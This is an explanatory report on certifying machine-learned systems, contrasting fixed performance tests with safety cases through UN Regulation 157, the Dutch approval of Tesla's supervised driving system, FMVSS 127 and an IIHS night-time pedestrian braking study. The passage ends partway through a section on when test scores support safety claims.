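# Performance standards and safety cases for certifying machine-learned systems

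## Two ways to certify a system that learned its behaviour

Certification is the step at which a public authority, or a maker answerable to one, declares a product safe enough to sell or use. It developed for machines that engineers had designed part by part, so an inspector could compare the finished machine with a drawing. A learned component, by contrast, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a written specification. The software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images is usually a learned component, and so is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude.

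Regulators can certify a machine-learned system against a performance standard, which sets a test and a pass mark. Or they can require the developer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Most regimes contain some of each. Much of the experience so far comes from automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active. The same choice now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In both fields the hardest problem is the open-world failure, a harmful failure in a situation that neither the designers nor the test authors had listed.

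### Tests with a pass mark

Before driving off on a British driving test, a learner must meet a performance standard by reading a parked car's number plate from 20 metres in good daylight. The rule sets the test, the conditions and the pass mark. The examiner doesn't need to understand how eyesight works, every candidate faces the same task, and the result is hard to dispute. But a candidate who sees badly at dusk can still pass.

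Regulatory theorists use "performance standard" more broadly than this section does. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) apply the term to any rule that specifies an outcome and leaves the means to the regulated firm, whereas a design standard prescribes the means. For plants beside a railway, a loose performance standard requires that they not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tight one requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. Under this broad definition, a law that told carmakers to avoid unreasonable crashes would count as a performance standard, and a safety case would be one way of meeting such a standard instead of an alternative to it. This section therefore uses the term only for tight standards that set a fixed test with a pass mark.

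A standard can also be too tight. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* points out that a standard so narrow that firms have only one realistic way to meet it is no better than an order to do that one thing. Performance can also be hard to measure. An inspector can continuously measure what comes out of a smokestack, but, as Coglianese and colleagues note, nobody can directly measure performance for rare and catastrophic events, so regulators have to rely on prediction. A track test of an automated car is such a prediction, since it uses a few dozen runs to represent years of traffic.

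### Approval before sale, or the maker's word

The two main systems of vehicle regulation differ on who certifies that a vehicle meets the rules, and when. Under type approval, which Europe uses, an authority must approve a vehicle type before its maker may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the standards, and the authority may check afterwards.

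The American version leaves more to manufacturers than many people expect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no approval stickers, labels or certificates, though it has run compliance tests since 1968. In a letter to a firm that wanted to make seat frames, NHTSA explained that makers need not submit test data, but advised them to keep it as evidence of due care. The law requires makers to use "reasonable care" in certifying, according to NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*. Makers must meet the performance requirements in the standards, but a notice from NHTSA (2020) explains that the test procedures govern the agency's own tests. A maker need not design a car so that the agency can run those tests on it.

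The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify". It also reports that many carmakers find the American system more stringent, but a lobby defending self-certification would be expected to report this.

An authority can grant type approval on the strength of a safety case, and a maker can certify its own car against a fixed test, so who certifies the car does not settle the choice between tests and arguments. But type approval developed around physical tests, and some years ago European officials began to doubt that these would be enough for automated driving. Galassi and Lagrange (2020), in *New approaches for automated vehicles certification*, a report for the European Commission, concluded that some simple physical testing "as in the traditional way" would not be enough because driving tasks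 and scenarios vary too much. They also report that the Dutch vehicle authority thought the European system unsustainable for cars with more than 100 million lines of software and wanted something closer to a driving licence for the software.

### Safety cases

A teacher who wants to take a class canoeing often has to write something like a safety case for the head of the school. The teacher claims that the children will be safe on this stretch of river in June because the water is slow and shallow and a qualified instructor will accompany every six children. The instructors' certificates and the river levels for recent summers go in an appendix as evidence. The head can question any step (what if it rains heavily the night before?) and can refuse permission, but there is no set pass mark. The argument fits this trip and this river in a way that a general test for school outings hardly could,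 but its value depends on how well the teacher imagines what could go wrong and how willing the head is to read it.

The formal version comes from Britain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its introduction to the nuclear industry to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires a licence to use a site for a nuclear installation, with certain exceptions. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice back to the 1950s. Habli co-wrote both papers, so the earlier date probably refers to informal practice and the later one to a formal requirement.

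The use of safety cases spread after an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Under regulations introduced in 1992, a case had to show adequate systems for managing safety and measures to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable, as the Health and Safety Executive (1995) explains in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*. From 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation unless the regulator had accepted its case. Kelly (2003) describes a general shift in Europe from compliance with prescriptive codes to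 requiring developers to argue that their systems are acceptably safe. The American standard UL 4600 later applied the method to automated vehicles, and since 2024 developers and government institutes have been drafting safety cases for frontier AI.

A safety case has three kinds of parts. A claim is what the developer asserts, evidence is the set of facts offered in support, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British inspectors, gives a specimen claim about reactor fuel. With some illustrative branches underneath, it looks like this:

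- Claim: the fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in, both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate.
  - Argument: metal tubes enclose the fuel, and they hold as long as they stay below a certain temperature. It is therefore enough to show that no anticipated fault heats them that far.
    - Evidence: calculations of the tube temperature in each anticipated fault.
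    - Evidence: a report comparing the computer code behind those calculations with experiments.
    - Evidence: operating records from similar reactors.

The layout helps a critic see which parts of the argument an objection affects. If the experiments used fresh fuel but the reactor will run fuel that has been in the core for years, that difference is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. It weakens the second item of evidence and, through it, the first, but doesn't affect the operating records. The claim also covers only faults "that the designers anticipate", and phrases like that deserve close attention from a reader who worries about open-world failures.

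The Office for Nuclear Regulation contrasts this way of thinking with following a set standard without asking whether doing so reduces the risk. In its guide for inspectors, the office also warns that a detailed structure of claims can give an illusion of rigour if nobody challenges it. It refers inspectors to the Haddon-Cave report, on the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, for the lesson that complexity alone can create false confidence.

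The Health and Safety Executive thought that offshore safety cases worked, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers in its survey of 21 companies generally approved of them, although they complained about the paperwork. But the regulator was assessing its own regime, soon after a catastrophe that had frightened the whole industry. Only nine of the 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited the Cullen report. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found very little research on whether the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. There is little more evidence for performance standards. Participants in a workshop that Coglianese and colleagues reported on in 2002 acknowledged that few studies had measured how effective these standards are,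 especially compared with other kinds of rule.

### What learning does to both

Engineers often picture their work as a letter V. They break the requirements for the whole machine into requirements for smaller and smaller parts down the left side, then test each part against its requirement up the right side. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has summed up the problem as "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", a line that Nolte, Salem and colleagues quote and partly dispute in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025).

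The bottom of the V is missing because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, so developers train a network on examples instead. ISO/PAS 8800, a recent international specification on AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as a construct that draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Whoever writes a performance standard therefore has no specification from which to derive a complete set of tests, and a safety case cannot use the very common argument that the specification is safe and the code does what it requires. Reading the network is a poor substitute for a specification, since Nolte and colleagues call it a factual black box, with up to trillions of interacting parameters.

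If a car's brakes stop it in time at 40 km/h and at 60 km/h, an engineer can be fairly sure they will at 50, because the physics between the two speeds is smooth. Much of a fixed test's authority comes from this kind of interpolation. A trained network is not guaranteed to behave as smoothly. It can represent very irregular relations between input and output, which makes it useful but also means that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. Passes at two points are therefore weaker evidence about the points between them, including when a safety case cites them.

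Retraining makes certification harder. When a programmer corrects ordinary software, colleagues can see which lines changed and retest whatever depends on them. Retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so the new version may handle the situation that prompted the change but fail in another that the old version handled. The old version's certificate and the evidence in its safety case therefore do not obviously apply to the new version.

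Developers can instead make arguments about the training data, for example that it covers the conditions the car will meet and that people labelled it correctly. Nolte and colleagues accept that such arguments are peculiar to AI, but they stress that the field still lacks good ways to connect a component's score with the vehicle's safety. A network that finds 99% of the pedestrians in a set of images gets the same score whether its misses are single frames scattered at random or all children in dark coats at dusk. In the first case the car will detect each person a fraction of a second later, but in the second it may not detect the children at all.

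### Known and unknown situations

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software fault. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers vehicles that work as built but are still dangerous, because the specification left something out or the sensors and algorithms are not good enough. ISO calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies and notes that their typical causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. A functional insufficiency can have no effect for years, until the vehicle encounters a condition that triggers it.

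The standard sorts situations into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stationary car ahead on a clear day. It is on the test list, and the system brakes. | Low sun blinds the camera. The developers know this and have to fix it or forbid driving in it. |
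| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody thought of. The system stops behind it anyway. | Open-world failures come from here. |

The last cell has no example because any situation someone could describe would already be known and belong one row up. The standard prescribes roughly this process of moving situations from unknown to known. Developers test the system against the known hazardous situations and reduce the danger they pose. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian-braking component, explains that they also search for unknown ones, which become known once found. Koopman and Widen's summary in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) is that developers continue until no unreasonable risk remains. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of unknown and unsafe situations as what is new in the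 method.

Knowing when to stop is difficult. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) emphasises that the areas represent numbers of situations, not amounts of risk. A developer can therefore shrink the unknown hazardous area a great deal and still leave the one situation that kills people. Risk depends on how often each situation occurs and how bad the harm is. For situations that nobody has identified, the evidence has to be statistical. Developers must drive a great deal and count the harms, and rare harms take an enormous mileage to measure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research literature, finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the set of hazardous situations is.

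A fixed list of tests covers only the known situations in the table's top row, since somebody had to think of each test. It helps with the unknown situations in the bottom row only if good performance on the tests carries over to them, which is hard to count on with a learned component because small changes of input can alter its behaviour. A safety case can include a claim about the unknown situations. ISO 21448 is closer to this approach, since it offers a general framework for arguments and leaves developers to set their own criterion for acceptable risk, such as one accident in so many kilometres. But the claim about unknown situations may not be justified, and a confidently worded argument could easily be less useful than one more test.

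### How much of this is about machine learning?

Machine learning may account for less of the difficulty in certifying vehicles than the talk of black boxes suggests. Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several German companies including Mercedes-Benz, argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open environment. Developers cannot foresee every situation that a vehicle will meet over its lifetime, even if they write every line of the software by hand.

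In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars as an automated vehicle approaches too fast to stop. Working back from the collision, the analysts find that the vehicle could not predict what hidden pedestrians would do, and that the specification never mentioned hidden areas. Hand-written software built from the same specification would have had the same gap. Only the repair is specific to machine learning, because the developers have to add labelled examples of hidden areas to the training data.

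The example is hypothetical, and the argument depends heavily on its details. If the specification mentioned hidden pedestrians and the training data included thousands of them, the network might still miss one because of the pattern on her coat. The learned component would then be at fault, because the environment would be no more open than the developers had assumed. Nolte and colleagues would not deny this, since they grant that AI brings its own specific risks. Their argument is best read as a warning against blaming every surprise on the neural network, and as such it seems sound.

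If the open environment is a main source of failures, better networks will not remove them, and someone has to keep monitoring the system after release. This practice, usually called in-service monitoring, means collecting and reporting safety-relevant events. Nolte and colleagues want evidence from the road to trigger a new evaluation and, in severe cases, a suspension of the fleet. ISO added a clause on the period of operation to the 2022 edition of its standard. Carmakers can at least narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A general-purpose AI model has no comparably precise limits, because people can type anything into it.

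### Four questions for a failure

Little research has examined how well either approach works overall, so the best evidence comes from particular failures and how the regime in force handled them. Asking the same four questions about each failure makes them comparable.

A failure may have been foreseeable even if the situation that caused it was "unknown" in the ISO sense, which means unknown to the developers. A fire crew, for example, can routinely face situations that are new to a software team. If outsiders could have named the situation in advance, the fault lies in how the developers or the test authors drew up their list of situations. If nobody could have, only safety margins and monitoring could have helped.

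A performance test may leave out a situation or include only an easier version of it. A safety case may overlook a hazard, or name it and then dismiss it on thin evidence. Omissions call for a longer list of situations or hazards to cover, but a hazard dismissed on thin evidence calls for a more critical reviewer.

It matters whether the checker was the maker alone, a public authority, or an outside reviewer whom the maker chose and paid. It also matters whether the checker only read documents or had a confirmatory test done as well, meaning a test run by or for the authority on a sample of what the safety case claims.

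A reviewer may find a problem before release, or in-service monitoring may reveal it after a near miss. Otherwise, people tend to learn of it from the police or the press, and by then somebody may already be hurt.

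## UN Regulation 157: fixed tests for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, dated 24 June 2020, was the first set of international rules for approving an automated driving system. It covers staying in lane on a motorway, which is among the easiest kinds of driving. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. National authorities use it to grant type approval to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. The driver may do something else while the system is driving, but has to take over when the car signals. The regulation comes closer than any other set of rules to certifying automated driving by prescribed tests with numerical pass marks.

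### Limits and tests

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the original version printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, covered only passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. In practice, this limited it to motorway traffic jams. In September 2020, before the regulation came into force, Germany proposed a limit of 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of regulatory documents. The amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which a car has nearly five times as much kinetic energy as at 60 km/h. It also allows lane changes. A system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes on its own to reach a safer stopping place if the driver fails to respond.

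An annex describes the track tests:

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Stay inside the lane markings, including on bends |
| Blocked lane | Stop behind a stationary vehicle, person or obstacle |
| Following | Avoid hitting a car in front that brakes as hard as it can |
| Cut-in | Avoid a car that moves into the gap ahead, within limits set by a formula |
| Cut-out | Stop for an obstacle that comes into view when the car in front changes lane |
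| Field of view | Detect other road users at the distances the maker has declared |

The amended regulation adds lane-change tests and test drives on public roads. A technical service, meaning a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, chooses the exact speeds and distances, so a manufacturer cannot tune the system to one known test run.

Some of the pass marks are simple distances. In the original version of the regulation, a car doing 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, and its sensors must reach at least 46 metres ahead.

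### The cut-in formula

Cut-ins are harder to regulate, because another driver can swerve in so close that no braking would help. The pass mark has to separate the cut-ins that a system must handle from the hopeless ones. The regulation does this with the time to collision, which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The clock starts when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the system must avoid a collision whenever

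time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Suppose an automated car is doing 130 km/h when a van pulls out ahead of it at 58 km/h. The closing speed is 72 km/h, or 20 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 33 metres before the car slows to the van's speed, and a 0.35-second delay before full braking adds 7 metres. The car therefore needs a gap of about 40 metres, or about 2.0 seconds at the closing speed. The formula gives the same result, 20/12 + 0.35 = 2.02 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if the van enters with 2.1 seconds to spare, but a collision would not breach this requirement if the van enters with only 1.9.

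The duty also applies only if the van holds its speed after pulling out and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the time to collision is measured. The formula therefore does not cover a van that pulls out and then brakes, as drivers do when they see a queue ahead.

### The careful driver

The regulation also contains a general ban on collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For situations with no specific pass mark, the original version judges whether a collision was preventable by comparing the system with "a competent and careful human driver". The 2023 version drops the comparison from that paragraph, but an annex still offers guidance on critical scenarios.

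The guidance uses a simple simulation of a careful driver. Once another car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Engineers replay a cut-in with this simulated driver, and any crash it avoids counts as preventable. The automated system has to avoid preventable crashes but isn't penalised for others. Repeating the simulation for thousands of combinations of speed, gap and drift produces a map with a boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes.

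The simulated driver reacts more slowly than the formula allows for, but brakes harder. With the van in the example, this driver needs about 55 metres, or 2.8 seconds, from the moment the drift becomes noticeable. If the van then takes 0.72 seconds to reach the point where the formula's timing starts, about 2.0 seconds remain, which is almost exactly the formula's threshold.

By the same rough calculation, the formula is stricter than the careful driver at closing speeds below about 22 m/s and more lenient above that. The exact crossover depends on how fast the other car drifts across. Under the old 60 km/h limit, the closing speed could never exceed 17 m/s, so a system that met the formula would always do better than the driver. At 130 km/h, a system can meet the formula and still do slightly worse than the driver it is supposed to match.

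The simulated driver is also careful only in a limited way. It brakes but never steers, and it does nothing until the other car has begun to drift. A good human driver notices that a van in the next lane is catching up with a lorry and eases off before the van starts to move over. So some crashes on the "unpreventable" side of the map are ones that good drivers avoid every day. The 2023 version requires "anticipatory behaviour", with cut-ins as one of its examples, but sets no numerical requirement for it.

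### What the tests leave out

The fixed requirement for pedestrians applies to someone in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h and whom the car would hit within 20 centimetres of its centre line. In the 2023 version, it also applies only when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system need only have "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The requirement does not cover a person running from a broken-down car to the hard shoulder at night, for several of these reasons, although this is probably the most common way for a car to encounter a pedestrian on a motorway.

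The regulation relies on the driver for many other unplanned events. Its examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling from a truck. In each case the car signals the driver to take over, and if nobody does, it brings itself to a stop. This is a sensible precaution on a motorway with an alert driver, but it works only if the system recognises that something is wrong, and it will not signal the driver if a learned component mistakes a fallen mattress for a shadow.

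The 2023 text acknowledges that a system might not fully avoid collisions in conditions other than those listed, and forbids it to switch itself off when they arise. More importantly, the maker must show the technical service how the system meets the safety requirements "in particular for conditions not tested" on the track. The technical service checks this by auditing the maker's safety concept, which describes the hazards the maker has identified and how the design deals with them. In the terms of ISO 21448, the tests sample the known situations and the audit has to cover the rest.

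Regulation 157 therefore already relies partly on argument, and does so exactly where open-world failures would occur. The later Regulation 185 relies on argument much more. It is hard to say how well the combination of tests and argument works, because makers have sold few cars with an approved automated lane keeping system and there is little crash data.

### Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, which drives in cities and on country roads as well as on motorways. It did not have to pass the tests in Regulation 157 because it is driver assistance, not automated driving. The driver remains responsible, must watch the road and must be able to take the wheel at once. Wagner, of the German Aerospace Centre, places lane keeping under Regulation 157 at essentially level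 3 on the usual scale of driving automation. *Article 39*, Tesla's published evidence for the approval, classes the company's system as level 2 and points out that the level describes who is responsible, not how capable the technology is. A more capable system can therefore face less demanding rules as long as a human is supposed to be watching.

The applicable rules, UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems, did not fit Tesla's system either. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The applicant must demonstrate at least an equivalent level of safety (Traficom, 2026). Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the system begin manoeuvres by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, one on motorways and the other elsewhere. The other three would let it begin a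 manoeuvre even after a warning about the driver's attention, corner harder than the regulation allows, and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match the traffic. Tesla argued that a neural network that learns from human driving is incompatible with deterministic rules.

Article 39 works much like a demand for a safety case, in that the maker claims equivalence and assembles evidence for it. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's submission drew on 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios, and documented compliance with over 400 requirements. RDW also ran its own confirmatory tests. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads. RDW compared European data from cars using the system with data from recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed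 Tesla's statistics.

This is much more than a track test, but outsiders cannot check most of it because RDW treats the manufacturer's information as commercially sensitive. RDW also softened its conclusion after a parliamentary debate in June, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" to "at least as safe". It based both claims on the strict monitoring of the driver.

Tesla reports that in North America, cars using the system had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company acknowledges that this comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and drivers may well switch the system on when driving is easy. Tests on fixed routes in six European cities avoid some of this problem. They produced no safety-critical events and a pass rate of 98.9% on 6,974 roundabouts,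 or about 77 failures.

As part of the approval, RDW now requires monthly in-service monitoring reports instead of annual ones. By the time RDW explained its decision, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That record is reassuring about frequent, obvious faults, but it is too short to show much about deaths. Roughly five people die for every billion kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so average drivers would most likely kill nobody over 24 million kilometres.

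### The objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC's letter to the European Commission, objected that research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. It also pointed to American investigations into whether the system runs red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare blinds its cameras. American crash investigators had concluded in March that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

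These are potential defeaters for the claim of equivalent safety. RDW has answered in general terms that the European and American software versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's North American collision rates also lose much of their value as evidence. RDW's own comparison largely avoids this problem because it used European driving, but ETSC was still entitled to ask how RDW had dealt with the specific faults under investigation.

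The argument over the driver matters most for open-world failures. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk, and warns that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it was not trained for. When that happens, a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, possibly while the system is turning it. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* adds that eye-tracking cannot detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it. Drivers are presumably most likely to stop paying attention after the system has worked well for months, and 18 months of testing by professionals would not necessarily reveal that.

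ETSC also objects to the procedure. The member states' committee meets in private, and if it authorises the exemption, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to match. One company's application could therefore determine what every carmaker may sell. ETSC (2026) told transport ministers in June that Europe has no equivalent of the American crash investigators, so it is unclear who would investigate a death or pass the findings to other countries.

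Review by other authorities has nonetheless changed the system. RDW had approved a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against EU-wide approval because of it, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that Tesla has since cut the margin to 10% and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The later reviewers found the problem without a crash or a new test, because the feature was in the application and they judged it differently than RDW had.

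Twelve other EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval, but the Commission considers further technical changes necessary. The committee may vote on 15 December 2026, and the proposal needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. According to Jakobi, the existing national approvals lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

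## Pedestrian emergency braking under a test and under a safety case

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians uses a camera, often with radar, to monitor the road ahead, and it brakes the car if the car is about to hit someone and the driver has not reacted. American regulators have written a performance standard for this function, and Swedish researchers have published a complete safety case for a system that performs it, so the two approaches can be compared on one task and applied to a real failure. In January 2025, American researchers reported that two of the three cars they tested did not slow down at all for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

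### The American standard

Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, and about 90% of those built in 2022 had it. But the promise covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h. In 2021 Congress ordered a binding standard, which became Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127).

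A 1966 law requires NHTSA to state its vehicle standards "in objective terms". Courts have read this to mean that a test must give the same result under the same conditions, and that passing must depend on instrument readings rather than opinions. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent part of an airbag rule back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the crash dummy precisely enough. This requirement suits self-certification, since manufacturers need to know exactly how the agency may later test their cars. It also makes a rule such as "the car must brake for any pedestrian, however dressed" very hard to enforce, because nobody can test every way a pedestrian might dress.

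NHTSA therefore specifies the pedestrian in detail. The adult and child mannequins have set dimensions, postures and radar reflections, and wear a black long-sleeved shirt and blue trousers. In the test scenarios, a mannequin crosses the road from the left or the right, runs out from behind parked cars, stands in the lane, or walks along it away from the car. The car approaches at speeds from 10 km/h up to a maximum of 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. Testers run some scenarios in darkness as well as daylight, with the headlights on low beam and on high beam. The car fails if it touches the mannequin at any speed.

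Some of the requirements go beyond these tests. The system must warn the driver and apply the brakes whenever a collision is imminent at speeds above 10 km/h. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that this duty extends to 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians and 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead. The duty is not obviously limited to pedestrians in black shirts, so a car that failed to brake for someone in a reflective jacket might breach it, but NHTSA's track tests would not reveal the breach.

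No one has had to comply with the standard yet. Carmakers petitioned against it within weeks, and in November 2024 NHTSA made small changes, including correcting an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario. It published the changes in the Federal Register (2024) under the same title as the original rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main lobby, sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold that February at the new administration's request, and according to Harris and colleagues it was still on hold in April 2026.

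The compliance date for most makers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The change is not yet final, despite the title of the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA proposed the delay because, it says, 2025 models have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The hard pass mark has made this shortfall plain. In 2024 NHTSA had judged the higher performance practicable because many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided the mannequin in its tests. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the change "an unnecessary delay".

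### Reflective clothing

The clothing study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. IIHS had earlier found that pedestrian braking reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but not on unlit roads at night, where the risk of death is highest. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) examined whether better street lighting or more conspicuous clothes would help.

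The testers drove three small SUVs from the 2023 model year towards a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near side or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips make a walking figure easy for human drivers to recognise, because people are good at reading a body's movement from a few moving points. Street lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. That made 24 combinations with low beams, plus two with high beams and black clothes. Each car had up to three runs per combination, and the testers stopped early if it consistently stopped for the mannequin or consistently failed to respond to it.

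| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Average cut in speed | 22% | 41% | 98% |
| Black clothes | Slowed only with street lighting or high beams | Slowed by 30% with no street lighting, 84% at 20 lux | Always stopped |
| White clothes | Slowed only with street lighting | Slowed by about a third | Always stopped |
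| Reflective jacket | Never slowed | Slowed by 53% to 62% | Always stopped |
| Reflective strips | Never slowed | Never slowed | Stopped in all runs but one |

Of the 167 runs, 59% ended in a collision. This rate pools all the outfits and lighting levels, so it reflects the cars' performance more than the effect of clothing. Clothing had the clearest effect on the Mazda. Under 20 lux of street lighting, it slowed by 84% for a mannequin in black but did not brake at all when reflective strips were added to the same clothes. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the figure, so the software detected separate bright segments instead of a person. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said it was "untenable" that clothes people wear for safety may hide them from the car (IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025)).

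The study shows that a car's good result with a pedestrian in one outfit can be worthless as a guide to its result with another, even on the same road in the same lighting. It doesn't quite show that a car can pass the federal test and then run over a road worker. None of these cars had to meet FMVSS 127, and on an unlit road with low beams the Honda did not slow for the mannequin in black either, while the Mazda lost less than a third of its speed. Both would very probably have failed the federal night tests with the mannequin in the standard outfit. A future Honda that passes with the black shirt may or may not brake for reflective strips, and the pass gives a buyer little reason to think it will.

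The Subaru coped with all four outfits, so the failure is not inherent in camera-based braking. Three models and a handful of runs per condition are too few to show how common the problem is across the market. Real safety clothing also puts the strips on fluorescent fabric, not on black, and Kidd and Spivey leave open whether that would help. The motoring association AAA has since tested the clothing that roadside-assistance crews wear. Its results at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The article also reports that the cars AAA tested avoided the pedestrian in 60% of night runs in 2025, up from none in 2019.

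Test organisations around the world use mannequins that meet the same kind of specification. Kidd and Spivey warn that this gives makers an incentive to develop against that mannequin, which may produce software that recognises little else well. They recommend more varied clothing in tests. Encounters with reflective clothing were foreseeable, since road crews and emergency workers wear reflective strips because they expect to stand in front of cars at night.

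### When a score is good evidence

Behind the clothing problem is a general question about when a measured score supports a claim about real use. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, a paper from the car supplier Bosch and the University of York, set it out as an implication:

if E(S) > target, then P(G | A) > required level.

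S is the sample of situations tested, and E(S) is the system's score on that sample. A is the set of assumptions about where the system will operate, for instance that pedestrians may be partly hidden. G is the guarantee, such as detecting the pedestrian, and P(G | A) is the probability that the system meets it when the assumptions hold. Anyone can repeat the measurement of E(S), but a regulator wants to know P(G | A), so somebody has to argue from the first to the second.

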